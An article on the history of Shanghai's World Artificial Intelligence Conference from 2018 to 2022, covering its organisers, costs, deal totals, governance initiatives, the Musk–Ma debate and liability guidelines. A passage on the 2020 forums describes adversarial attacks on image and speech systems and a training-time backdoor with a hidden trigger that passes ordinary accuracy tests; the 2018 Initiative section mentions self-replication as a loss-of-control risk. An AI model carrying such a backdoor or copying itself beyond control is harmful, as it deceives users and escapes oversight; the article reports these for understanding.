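# Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2018–2022

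## What was the World AI Conference, and why did Shanghai hold it?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai where companies exhibit AI products, officials and executives give speeches, and specialists meet in smaller forums on subjects from chips to law. Shanghai's city government and six national bodies held the first edition in September 2018. China has since used WAIC for diplomacy on AI, and President Xi Jinping attended in person in 2026. The first five editions, from 2018 to 2022, had a more local and commercial purpose.

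WAIC included some research, but it was more commercial than the meetings where AI researchers present papers selected by reviewers. In 2021, researchers from 62 institutions entered 132 papers for a young authors' prize. In their report on that year's event, the organisers, WAIC (2021), also counted 324 exhibitors on 40,000 square metres of floor and eight matchmaking sessions for 200 buyers. People in sales, marketing, purchasing and distribution made up 38 per cent of the audience, and people from schools and universities 12 per cent. Jack Ma, then chairman of the online retailer Alibaba, drew a similar contrast in 2018. According to the transcript in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, he told the audience that such gatherings used to be for technicians and engineers, and praised Shanghai's for having quite another meaning.

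WAIC was a state-sponsored trade fair with plenary speeches and a very large number of forums. Governance forums, meaning sessions on rules, ethics or risk, were a small part of the programme but not an obscure one. The main governance forum of 2021 drew about 1.5 million online views, the fifth-highest of any session, compared with 7.6 million for the plenary on industry and 72.8 million for the opening ceremony.

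### The five editions

| Year | Dates | Theme | Format | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17–19 September | A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence | In person | 170,000 |
| 2019 | 29–31 August | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Possibilities | In person | 240,000 |
| 2020 | 9–11 July | Intelligent Connectivity, Indivisible Community | Mostly online, with a virtual exhibition | 2.36 million visits to the virtual exhibition |
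| 2021 | 8–10 July | A Connected World, a City of Many Minds (translated from the Chinese) | In person and online | 140,000 on site; 383 million online views |
| 2022 | 1–3 September | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse | Mostly online, with a physical exhibition | 638 million online views; no on-site figure at the closing |

The first two attendance figures come from Zhu (2019), in *WAIC 2020 to be held in Shanghai in July*, and the 2020 figure comes from Xinmin Weekly (2020). For 2021, the city repeated the organisers' figures in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022). At that meeting, in February 2022, officials still planned to hold the next conference in July. Shanghai then went into lockdown, and by August the commission had published new dates in *The 30-day Countdown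 Press Conference of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2022* (2022). The closing figures for 2022 come from 叶 (2022), in *2022世界人工智能大会圆满闭幕*.

The columns can't be used to compare all five years. An online view may last only a minute, and one person can account for dozens. Floor space is a better guide to how the fair itself grew and shrank. The organisers give 5,000 square metres for 2018, 17,000 for 2019 and 40,000 for 2021. *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (Wang, 2022) reports that it fell to 15,000 in 2022. The exhibition was also less international than its name suggests. Of the 324 exhibitors in 2021, 136 were from Shanghai and only 16 came from outside mainland China.

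### Hosts and organisers

Seven bodies hosted the 2018 edition. USITO, in *China’s top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), listed them:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
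- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the Shanghai Municipal Government

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the event, according to TechNode (2018). Neither the justice ministry nor the foreign ministry was among the hosts.

The city did most of the organizing, led by its Commission of Economy and Informatization, the department for industrial policy. Xuhui District supplied the first site, a redeveloped stretch of riverfront called the West Bund, and had its own reasons to host. It was building two towers there, each about 200 metres high, as an AI business centre, and more than 50 AI companies had moved into the district since January, as Wenhui Daily's *世界在聆听上海的“未来之声”* reported just before the opening.

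Five days before the first edition, the commission gathered its staff and volunteers to go over the reception of guests and back-up plans for power and communications. Lu Xiaochun, the commission's party secretary, urged them to improve their "political position" as well as their service, according to the commission's *Two commissions held a mobilization meeting of service assurance* (2018). A notice to reporters, the Shanghai Municipal Government Information Office's *The 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2018), gives the planned guest list as ten top scientists, fifty academicians, a hundred chief executives and a hundred young specialists. Reporters could use the same notice to register for the China International Industry Fair, which opened in Shanghai two days after WAIC.

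Hosting the first four editions cost the city 146.87 million yuan, or about 37 million a year, according to a spending review, Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *世界人工智能大会办会费用（2018-2021 年）*. The commission hired outside organisers through government procurement, and by 2021 the chief one was Donghao Lansheng, a state-owned exhibition group. The accounting firm that carried out the review rated the project "good", with 86.8 points, but found that the contracts did not define the organisers' duties clearly enough and that the commission did not monitor their spending closely enough.

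The same review is the best evidence of what the city expected for its money. The accountants reported that overall exhibitor satisfaction was above 95 per cent, but that it was 90.2 per cent for finding sales leads and 93.4 per cent for collecting customer information, both of which they judged below target. They also regretted that plenaries and themed forums had fallen from 33 per cent of all forums in 2018 to 13 per cent in 2021. Their published summary includes no measure of whether forums on law or ethics achieved anything.

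### The industrial purpose

WAIC began 14 months after the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. It also called for laws, ethical norms and safety supervision, but its numerical targets were industrial. Such national plans leave much of the work to provinces and cities, which compete for companies and for Beijing's favour. Shanghai published its own opinion on how to implement the plan.

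*构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类* (王, 2018), a commentary published in a Shanghai daily during the first edition, answered the question "why Shanghai?" on economic grounds. The city had the industrial base and the talent, it needed a new source of growth, and a city of its size could use AI in public services. Officials made a similar case. Before the first edition, Chen Mingbo, the commission's director, said the city's AI sector had an output of 70 billion yuan in 2017, and that the city expected more than 100 billion within two to three years. He also spoke of an AI fund of over 100 billion yuan, according to *Shanghai to hold global conference on AI in Sept* (He, 2018). The fund that organisers announced at the close of WAIC 2019 was expected to be only 10 billion yuan, according to *WAIC 2019 Closes with $1.39 Bn Commitment* (PR Newswire, 2019). The sector did grow, and by July 2021 the city put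 the scale of its larger AI firms at more than 220 billion yuan, though it may not have counted the same things as in 2017.

More than 200 companies took part in the first edition, 142 of them as exhibitors. The organisers made deal signings a centrepiece of later editions. At the close of the 2020 edition, companies and funds, including Baidu and Huawei, signed 36 industrial projects and eight investment-fund projects, worth over 30 billion yuan in total.

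The organisers' headline figure for 2021 was 155 projects worth 110.7 billion yuan, but the city had counted everything signed since the previous year's event, according to 马 and 叶 (2021). At the closing ceremony, companies signed 26 projects worth a little over 10 billion yuan, according to China's State Council (2021). So roughly nine-tenths of the headline sum came from deals made at other times of the year.

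The following summer's figures were inconsistent. In late August 2022, Wu Jincheng, by then the commission's director, said deals at all past editions totaled more than 60 billion yuan (Jin 2022, *Shanghai Is Emerging as New AI Tech Hub, Official Says*). Eight days later he gave a total of 90.5 billion for two years alone (Jin 2022, *2022 WAIC Deals Bring Two-Year Total to USD13.1 Billion, Official Says*). Neither figure fits with 110.7 billion for a single year. Perhaps the commission counted only "key" projects in one case and all projects in another. Either way, companies at a signing ceremony only state what they intend to spend, so the totals are much better evidence of what the city wanted from WAIC than of what it got.

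### The expert committee and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The city also set up a committee of experts to advise on its AI strategy. Xu Kuangdi, an engineer and former mayor of Shanghai, led it, with Pan Yunhe, a former executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as a deputy. When the committee met in January 2019, vice-mayor Wu Qing asked for advice on how to develop AI faster in the city and on the next WAIC. The experts recommended innovation centres, public platforms, wider use of AI in manufacturing and city services, and new university departments. They wanted WAIC 2019 to be held "at a higher level", alongside academic conferences that would improve Shanghai's image.

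All this comes from the commission's *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019), which also includes a long list of those present. The list has scientists, university heads and executives from firms such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The commission identified no one on it as a lawyer or an ethicist, and the account of the discussion does not mention risk. The people who raised law, ethics and risk at WAIC came in through the forums instead.

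Acting mayor Gong Zheng unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a city-backed research institute, at WAIC on 11 July 2020, during the ceremony where companies signed that year's deals (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The city also launched an industry association and an open-source AI lab there, and presented them all as parts of an industrial ecosystem.

### Xi Jinping's letter

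A letter from Xi Jinping partly explains why WAIC had forums on law, ethics and safety, even if its purpose was industry. On 17 September 2018 Li Qiang, then party secretary of Shanghai and later China's premier, opened the first edition by reading out Xi's message of congratulation. Most of it was about growth, cooperation and better public services, but Xi also wrote that AI raised new problems in five areas, and that countries would have to work on them together. The commission's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) lists the five in English as "law, security, employment, ethics and government governance".

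The Chinese phrase behind the clumsy last item, *zhengfu zhili* (政府治理), refers to how a government does its own job. Most English versions shorten it to "governance", which a reader today will take to mean rules for AI. Xi's wording was closer to the problem of running a state in which AI is everywhere.

Such a letter carries weight because of how officials read it, although it is not an order and has no legal force. MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains that China's leaders do not declare their policy priorities outright, so observers infer them from what leaders and official bodies keep repeating. A personal message from Xi, followed by a speech in person from vice-premier Liu He, signalled to local officials that they could safely spend money and attention on AI. People with quite different interests quoted the letter at once. On the newspaper page that carried Wang's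 commentary, the chairman of an online health company read it as a direction for medical AI, while Liu Xianquan, a professor of criminal law in Shanghai, saw a reason to draft laws before the harms arrived. Xi's own list of five problem areas was probably the best justification available to the organisers of a governance forum.

Xi also sent a letter to a rival event in Tianjin, the World Intelligence Congress, in May 2019, according to a press release on AETOS Wire (2019). Two letters in eight months suggest that the priority was AI, and that Shanghai was one of several cities to benefit.

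### *Anquan*, initiatives, guidelines and laws

The second of Xi's five areas was *anquan* (安全), a word that is hard to translate in nearly every document from the conference because it covers both "safety" and "security". The Chinese terms for food safety and national security both use it. English speakers associate "AI safety" with systems that do harm by accident or slip out of control, and "AI security" with hackers, spies and armies, but a Chinese author can write *anquan* without choosing between the two.

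Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and they are not consistent. In his letter, Xi proposed that countries protect *anquan* together. China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) translates this as "safeguard security", and the commission's version has "keep security". But the title of a forum the next day called for attention to the *anquan* of intelligent systems and for guarding the future of humanity, and there "safety" is the more natural reading. The advance programme for that day's *anquan* dialogue listed ethics, national security and network security as its three themes. The English word on the cover of a WAIC document is therefore weak evidence of the intended meaning, and the only sound method is to check which harms the document describes.

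The forum with that title produced the Shanghai Initiative, according to *憧憬人工智能的未来 不能忽视硬币的另一面* (沈, 2018). An initiative (倡议, *changyi*) is a public statement of principles that others are invited to follow. It is not binding, even on the people who wrote it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

A guideline goes into more detail about what developers, companies or officials should do. Companies that need a ministry's approval have good reason to comply with its guidelines, but a guideline from a conference forum has no regulator behind it and in practice has about the same force as an initiative.

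The National People's Congress or its standing committee passes national laws, and courts and agencies enforce them. State Council regulations, ministry rules, and the local regulations that Shanghai's people's congress can pass rank below national laws but are also binding within their scope. WAIC could make none of these, but it could easily produce a lot of advice. Xinmin Weekly counted 27 reports and initiatives at the 2020 conference alone.

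## What did the 2018 and 2019 editions say about the dangers of AI?

Speakers raised the dangers of AI on WAIC's very first morning. Ma Huateng, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that criminals in China were already using AI to spread viruses less visibly and target online fraud more precisely. According to Fujian University of Technology's transcript, he then put four questions to people working on AI around the world. Could algorithms become transparent and explainable? How could people keep AI from harming individuals or humanity, and would a particular person still have to answer for its decisions? Would as many people as possible share in the benefits? Could AI systems repair their own flaws fast enough to be reliable? Robin Li, chairman of the search company Baidu, who spoke after Ma, said that the highest principle of AI was to be "safe and controllable".

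Both men spent most of their time on products, but experts returned to explanation, control and responsibility in the documents they issued at WAIC over the following year.

### The Shanghai Initiative

Industry experts and academicians presented the Shanghai Initiative on 18 September 2018. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reported its main points, including a call for "risk assessment and security oversight on critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication" to keep AI "oriented to the future".

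A system that improves itself may become something its developers never tested, and one that copies itself to other computers may keep running after its operators switch off the original. Researchers in frontier AI safety now study both as routes to loss of control, so people at WAIC had at least thought of such risks by 2018. The passage is only about a sentence long, though, and He's report does not cover who should assess the risk, when they should do so, or what should happen to a system that failed.

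The experts also wanted a way to establish who is responsible for AI security and to divide that responsibility, using both law and ethical norms, with different arrangements for different uses. They pledged to keep algorithms fair and said that AI must not undermine users' privacy or data security.

On military matters they called for efforts to prevent "threats to global peace and stability" from the abuse of AI. The word "abuse" did not cover ordinary military use, so a government that was developing AI weapons could have agreed to the pledge. The people making it also had no authority to commit an army to it.

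The Initiative uses *anquan* in both senses, covering safety problems such as self-replication and security problems such as data theft. Yang Peng, a security manager at Tencent, was plainly thinking of security when he asked countries to coordinate on cyber security and described how his company used algorithms against fraud. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, took Xi's letter as a sign that China would welcome cooperation against misuse.

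沈's account of the forum is a better guide to what worried the participants, and most of it concerns more immediate problems. On privacy, the participants pointed out that an AI system can combine seemingly unrelated scraps of data to work out a person's habits or even character. It can do this even without names, so anonymising data may no longer protect anybody. They cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained the data of large numbers of Facebook users. They also feared that the big internet companies would use what they knew about loyal customers to overcharge them.

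They also discussed the "black box", an algorithm whose decisions nobody outside can check, and gave three reasons why one stays closed:

- The company that owns the algorithm can claim it as a trade secret.
- If the company does publish the source code, most people lack the skill to follow it.
- The algorithm may be so complex that its own programmers can't explain a given decision.

A disclosure law would deal with the first reason and do little about the other two.

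The sharpest disagreement was over jobs. 沈 describes "conservatives", who regarded keeping AI controllable as an absolute requirement and wanted to slow its spread in labour-intensive industries until new kinds of work appeared. The objection was that any country that slowed down would endanger itself, since AI could widen the gap between nations very quickly. This is the familiar arms-race argument, and it applies just as well to slowing down for safety, though 沈 doesn't extend it that far. "Progressives" thought the job losses were unavoidable and wanted to use the new wealth to give every citizen enough for a decent life. No one could settle how long it would take to get from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, to "strong" AI, which has general abilities like a person's.

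The experts admitted in the Initiative that they could see some of the dangers but that the responses to them needed more thought and effort. On 19 September a separate meeting of about 250 lawyers, officials and company representatives issued the Shanghai Initiative on AI and the building of the future rule of law. It was the second "Shanghai initiative" to come out of the first WAIC in two days, and the city soon added a third.

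### The security committee's text of July 2019

On 2 July 2019, the city set up an expert committee on the security of the AI industry, with He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as director. National principles for "responsible AI" had been published two weeks earlier, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives them in English. The new committee was an offshoot of the committee that advised Shanghai on AI strategy, and its secretariat was based at a research institute for the network-security industry. This time a vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society represented the lawyers.

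The new committee's first document, the "Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai", had eight aims, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The committee wanted AI development to be planned with the future in mind and to put people first, with clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation.

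The 2019 text looks very much like the Shanghai Initiative of ten months before. Its English title could easily be a translation of the 2018 Chinese title, 人工智能安全发展上海倡议. Five of the eight aims match points in He's report: the future, responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use. The other three do not appear in it, but a short news story could have left them out. The commission also described the text as "protecting the future of human beings", which is almost the title of the forum that produced the 2018 Initiative.

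On the other hand, the commission didn't mention any earlier version, and wrote that the committee had drawn on the consensus about AI security in China and abroad. A new committee could still adopt an old text as its first document. The committee most likely reissued the earlier text, perhaps with changes, but the two summaries aren't enough to confirm this. If it did, the city endorsed the passage on self-improvement and self-replication. The commission's summary has only the phrase "facing the future" where that passage would be.

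The committee was also to evaluate major projects and study security in important areas of use. At the founding meeting, He Jifeng announced a worldwide call for case studies and papers, with the results due at WAIC 2019.

### Elon Musk and Jack Ma

That edition opened on 29 August 2019 with a much more famous discussion of the subject, between Jack Ma and Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla. Chinese media called it the "clash between the two Mas", according to CGTN (2019), because Musk's name in Chinese is Masike. Reporters disagreed about how much of a clash it was. In Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), a Bloomberg story, the two men "sparred", whereas Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference* describes alternating monologues. The transcript in Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* supports Pandaily's description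 for most of the session, but the two men did argue directly about whether people can build something smarter than themselves.

Musk began by saying that people underestimate AI because they imagine it as a clever human. He expected the gap between AI and people to be at least as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees, and said that AI researchers' biggest mistake was to assume that they themselves were intelligent. He wasn't sure what to do about it, "but I hope they're nice". His one practical suggestion was a fast connection between brains and computers, which his company Neuralink works on.

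Ma said he had never worried about machines controlling people. He thought it impossible, because people invent machines and "humans can never create another animal that is smarter than humans". "I very much disagree with that," Musk answered, and added that people were not the last step in evolution.

Ma asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than they were. Musk cited computers that play board games. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one, and a successor had then beaten AlphaGo by a hundred games to nil. Musk said computers would soon surpass people "in every single way", unless civilisation ended first.

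Ma replied that computers are clever but people are smart. He said cleverness comes from knowledge and smartness from experience. He thought playing Go against a computer was as stupid as racing a car on foot. Musk then asked him to name something that people do better. Ma did not name anything at first, but said that people would invent tools much cleverer than computers, which somewhat supports Musk's case. Later he answered that machines do better where there is order and logic, and people do better where there is neither, as when they fall in love.

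Musk also made a more general argument based on degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways a situation can vary. Chess has many more than draughts, Go has many more than chess, and reality has the most of all. AI had already beaten people at all three games, so he expected it to surpass them in reality too. The weakness of this argument in 2019 was that all the successes he named were in games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Those victories were good evidence that machines could overtake people at similar tasks, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in "every single way", let alone soon.

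Ma had made his case better the year before, in Chinese. In his speech at the 2018 opening, he said that machines have *zhineng* (智能), intelligence, but only people have *zhihui* (智慧), wisdom. According to Fujian University of Technology's transcript, he accepted that machines could be cleverer, faster and stronger than people, but said they would never have values, dreams or love. He disliked the Chinese term for AI, which means "man-made intelligence", because he thought it was self-flattering. He preferred "machine intelligence", since a machine should think in its own way. His real fear was that human wisdom would stop growing. When he used "clever" and "smart" in 2019, he was presumably attempting the same distinction in English, but much of it got lost.

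Even the better version of the argument doesn't establish Ma's conclusion. Machines that never acquire wisdom or love might still slip out of human control, because cleverness alone could be enough for that. A very clever machine without values is close to what people who worry about AI fear.

Neither man proposed any rules for developers. Ma wanted schools to teach more art, singing and dancing, so that children would learn to be creative. In 2018, though, he had said that governments should care whether people die on the roads, but leave the market to decide whether driverless cars replace taxis.

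### The 2019 Guidelines

The lawyers proposed far more. The 2019 Guidelines carry the names of two WAIC events, a security summit and the Rule of Law Forum, but no individual authors. At the forum, the Shanghai Law Society released a survey of AI laws and cases worldwide, according to the Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019).

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published a full English translation of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019). The translators write in their introductory note that the document was released just before the conference opened. That date is probably slightly off, since the document is dated 30 August, the day after the opening, and a news site published it the same day.

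The drafters meant to take up a few key issues each year. They chose five for 2019.

| Issue | Risks | Proposed legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical flaws; designers' biases; black boxes | Test important applications; require explainable systems; have both government and companies supervise algorithms |
| Data | Misuse of personal data; theft and tampering; poor or contaminated data | Stricter data laws with graded levels of control; support for methods that need less data; shared training databases |
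| Intellectual property | Rivals who copy an algorithm by rewriting its code; unclear rights over data and AI-made works | Broader and faster patents; clear ownership of data; protection for AI-made works that qualify |
| Employment | Lost occupations; too few people with the skills for new jobs; wider income gaps | Supervise the replacement of workers; retrain them; redistribute income |
| Liability | Many possible culprits; harm from misuse, hacking or self-learning systems | Hold people and companies liable according to fault; pursue hackers; insure against unforeseeable hazards |

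"Loss of control" appears under the first of these, as a result of black boxes. The drafters reasoned that AI systems increasingly teach themselves and keep changing, so users can't follow how they work and developers find them harder and harder to explain. This "will lead to a loss of control over technology". People lose control here because they no longer understand the machine, and nothing in the passage suggests that the machine might resist them. The drafters therefore said that developers should design systems that people can understand, and keep adjusting them to human values. Under data, they also warned that an attacker who steals or alters a system's data could send it "out of control".

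The Guidelines don't mention self-replication or military misuse, which both appear in the 2018 Initiative. Lawyers writing about patents and damages had little reason to discuss weapons, and the security committee had listed "peaceful use" among its aims only eight weeks earlier, so the omission doesn't show that people in Shanghai had stopped worrying about these dangers.

Some of the risks are risks to business. On intellectual property, the drafters worried that copyright protects an algorithm's code but not its function, so a competitor could write different code that does the same thing. They also found patents too slow and too hard to get. These are reasonable complaints for an AI company, but they have little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. On data, the drafters asked for stricter control of personal information but also for more sharing and cheaper data. Companies could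 meet both demands by sharing only harmless data, but the drafters had just warned that AI can extract sensitive facts from data that looks harmless, and they didn't explain how sharing would avoid this.

They combined parts of both 2018 camps' views on employment. They expected AI to replace skilled professionals as well as people in repetitive jobs, and wanted the replacement to be "orderly", with government help for the low and middle earners it affected. They also wanted companies to keep making large profits from AI, and the state to redistribute some of the gains afterwards.

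### Who pays when a robot injures someone?

The rules on liability are the most concrete part of the Guidelines. The Guidelines class AI products as "tools" with no legal personality. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, for example, the robot can't owe the worker damages, but its designers, producers, operators and users can.

(a) *The designer was at fault.* If the designer had set the robot's stopping distance too short, the designer pays the 100,000 yuan. If the warehouse company had also switched off a warning alarm, the two split the cost by degree of fault. A designer who was 70 per cent at fault would pay 70,000 yuan, and the company would pay 30,000.

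(b) *A hacker took control of the robot.* The hacker is accountable, but that does little to help the worker if the police never find the hacker or the hacker has no money. The drafters also didn't say what happens if the producer had left a known security hole open. Under their general principle the producer should pay a share, but the sentence on hacking mentions only the hacker.

(c) *Nobody could have foreseen the hazard.* The robot's cameras might fail to detect a new kind of reflective vest, and no one could have predicted this with the technology available when the designers began work. No one is at fault in this case, so the drafters suggested "mechanisms such as insurance" to spread the cost. They didn't say who would have to buy the policy, or whether the worker would get the full 100,000 yuan.

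This was only a proposal, and a worker injured in 2019 would have had to rely on existing law. The proposal also leaves a gap, because the less a developer understands a system, the easier it is to argue that an accident was unforeseeable and belongs under case (c) rather than case (a). The drafters' demand for explainable systems would help to close that gap, but only if a court treated the failure to build one as a fault in itself.

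They also listed future AI systems with "self-learning" and "self-awareness" among the causes of harm. They wrote no separate rule for accidents caused by such systems, though these fit none of the three cases neatly. They wrote that AI products were tools "in this age of weak artificial intelligence", but didn't say what would follow if that age ended.

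## What did the governance forums do from 2020 to 2022?

Jack Ma spoke by hologram at the third WAIC in July 2020. He said that at the time of his 2019 debate with Musk, people had worried about machines replacing them, but now they wanted machines to take over more work as fast as possible so that nobody had to stand on the front line against the virus (Wenhui Daily, 2020).

The organisers moved almost everything online. Many speakers joined by video, and a "3D virtual AI home" replaced the exhibition halls. More than 150 Chinese and foreign companies showed products there, according to Xinmin Weekly, and it stayed open until the end of July. On an "international day", dozens of mayors spoke about using AI to run their cities, from Shanghai and from venues in Germany, South Korea and Singapore.

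Video links made it easy to add foreign speakers, but foreign visitors still had to get into China, which kept strict border controls until January 2023. In 2021, at least 166 of the 1,261 speakers were foreign, about one in eight, though WAIC did not separately count those who spoke from abroad. The organisers divided the people who attended in person among seven regions of China, and the shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that few or no visitors came from abroad. The breakdown may have left out a few foreigners, since the city government of Gwangju, in South Korea, sent one of the 92 visiting delegations. Without similar figures for other years, it is uncertain how far the number of foreign visitors fell.

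### The national principles of June 2019

By 2020 the governance forums had a national text to work from. An expert committee set up to advise China's science ministry on AI governance had published eight principles for "responsible AI" on 17 June 2019. The table uses DigiChina's translation.

| Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Serve human well-being; respect human rights; prevent abuse |
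| Fairness and justice | Remove bias from data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Protect the environment; help disadvantaged groups adapt; avoid monopolies over data and platforms |
| Respect for privacy | Set limits on the use of personal data; let people withdraw their consent |
| Security/safety and controllability | Make systems more transparent, reliable and resistant to tampering |
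| Shared responsibility | Settle who answers for what; tell people about possible risks |
| Open collaboration | Work across borders towards a broad agreement on AI governance |
| Agile governance | Adjust the rules as the technology changes; look for risks early |

The clause closest to frontier AI safety comes at the end, under agile governance. DigiChina translates it as a call to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". An English version on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website refers to the "potential risks of higher level of AI in the future". The committee did not define "advanced", give an example of such a risk, or propose any limit on what developers may build. The 2018 Shanghai Initiative was more specific, mentioning self-improvement and self-replication, but a national committee's principles carry more weight with officials.

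### The 2020 recommendations

Principles this broad leave open who should do what. At WAIC 2020 a Shanghai committee offered nine recommendations for putting them into practice. Its members advised the city's "pilot zone" for AI, an area where the central government lets a city try out new technology and policies. Xinmin Weekly (2020) summarised the nine items as one platform, four tasks and four systems:

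- *The platform* was a worldwide network for research and exchange on AI governance, which would draw on the ideas of different cultures.
- *The tasks* were to draw up standards for AI governance, get industries to regulate themselves, collect and spread examples of best practice, and support research on safe and trustworthy technology.
- *The systems* were for evaluating AI, supervising it, training people to govern it, and providing the support that all this work would need.

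The magazine called this the first proposal in China for carrying out the national principles systematically. It was more practical than another list of values. But the summary contains no deadlines, budgets or responsible agencies, and the magazine expected the proposal only to "provide a reference" for later work. The supervision system would have mattered most, but a supervisor needs legal power to inspect products and order changes, and an advisory committee could not grant that power.

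Some of the nine match particular principles. For example, the platform matches open collaboration, and evaluation matches safety and controllability. None is clearly about the risks of more advanced AI, although research on "safe and trustworthy technology" could be interpreted broadly enough to include them.

At the same conference, the Shanghai Law Society scored China's legal progress on AI. Zhou (2020), in *Shanghai has sound progress in rule of law for AI*, reported an index of 83.79 for 2019, which the society considered generally good, though it found that legal theory lagged behind practice. The index is hard to take seriously as a measure of law because one of its six components was market size, so higher AI sales could apparently raise the score without any change in the law.

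### Opaque networks, biased hiring and altered road signs

Scientists at the 2020 forums described the faults that such standards and tests would have to catch. John Hopcroft, a Cornell University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, expected people to depend on AI as they do on power grids and telephone networks, and thought hackers might fight future wars. He therefore wanted developers to use reliable software design methods so that AI systems would not break down or succumb to attacks, according to Chen (2020) in *如何给AI安一颗“良芯”？*.

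Chen's article also explains why that is difficult with neural networks, the learning programs behind most modern AI. A simple network has one layer between the layer that takes in data and the layer that gives the answer. A deep network has many, which makes it the kind of "black box" that had worried participants in 2018. Such networks can also fail badly on unfamiliar pictures. In Xinmin Weekly's examples, a network mistook an upside-down fire engine for a sledge and a close-up of a bus window for a punchbag.

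Hopcroft traced bias to "generalisation", the step in which a program applies what it learned from one set of data to new cases. If men hold most senior posts in the data, a hiring program will tend to choose men for them. Similarly, a system that learned from Chinese examples may give poor answers to American problems, and vice versa.

The magazine's historical example shows how easily people can miss this. In the 1980s, St George's medical school in London used a program to screen applicants, and its choices almost matched the human selectors'. The managers took that as evidence that the program could replace people. But the program had learned to imitate the selectors, so it was deducting 15 points from applicants who did not have a European name. Checking whether such a program agrees with human judges can't reveal a prejudice that the judges share.

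Women made up less than a tenth of the speakers at the conference's first two editions, and in 2020 the organisers added a forum for women in AI. Wenhui Daily's report on the forum warned that if most developers were of one sex, they might keep overlooking the needs of the other.

Jiang Yugang, dean of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, talked about deliberate attacks on AI systems. An attacker can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that a person still recognizes it but a machine misidentifies it. Similar changes could make a car misread an 80 km/h speed limit as a stop sign, which might cause it to brake in fast traffic. Jiang said that faint noise can also fool speech recognition, and that changing a single letter can make a program misclassify a text.

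Jiang considered a "backdoor" a more advanced kind of attack. The attacker interferes with the training so that the system learns to respond to a secret trigger, and Jiang's example of a trigger was a pair of glasses. An attacker could, for instance, teach a face-recognition lock that anyone wearing a particular pair is the company's director. The lock would still recognise everyone else correctly, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. The kind of evaluation system the Shanghai committee wanted would have to look for hidden triggers as well as count mistakes.

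All these examples involve programs that sort pictures, words or people into categories. Zhang Bo, who headed Tsinghua University's AI institute, criticized the same technology more generally. He said on the opening day that deep learning was still unsafe, unreliable and impossible to explain in some uses, and that he hoped a "third generation" of AI would combine it with explicit knowledge.

### How early should governments regulate?

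Stephen Schwarzman, chairman of the American investment firm Blackstone, proposed five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. He argued that the sooner conferences put forward such principles and people applied them, the better the chance of avoiding harm.

Most of Schwarzman's list overlaps with the national principles, but he was stricter on some points. He said that AI must never cause foreseeable or unintended harm. If a system made bad decisions, its developers had to be able to remove the problem and take compulsory remedial measures. The 2019 Guidelines had accepted that some accidents would be unforeseeable and had suggested insurance for them, but Schwarzman's standard does not obviously allow for accidents that are nobody's fault.

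Yin Qi, chief executive of the facial-recognition company Megvii, said that five years earlier Megvii had been the first company in the world to use the technology in finance. No industry standards or laws covered it, he said, so the company chose to "govern while developing". In July 2019 it set up what he called the first AI governance committee at a Chinese AI company. He compared unresolved legal and ethical conflicts to time bombs that could destroy a firm.

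Yin's main concern was who owns the rights to data about a person's face. He wanted national standards for this and for how companies exchange and price data. Megvii trains its products on faces, so it has a commercial interest in a market for this data. Still, his account is evidence that a lack of law can be a problem for companies, since Megvii had to write contracts without knowing what rights it was buying.

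Tencent drew nearly the opposite lesson in a white paper it released at the same conference. The company argued that countries were competing fiercely over AI, and that a country could weaken itself by regulating too early or too much. It wrote that lawmakers should not overreact to occasional problems, or "refuse to eat for fear of choking", as a Chinese idiom puts it. It asked for trials, pilot schemes and a "safe harbour" where companies could test AI without the usual legal risk while officials reviewed and adjusted the rules.

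Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a rule. A government could adopt Schwarzman's principles at once and still leave detailed regulation until it knew more. Trials would also suit a technology that changes quickly, if somebody acted on the results. The argument from competition is weaker, because in five or ten years a company could still say that it was too early to regulate, as long as other countries were developing AI.

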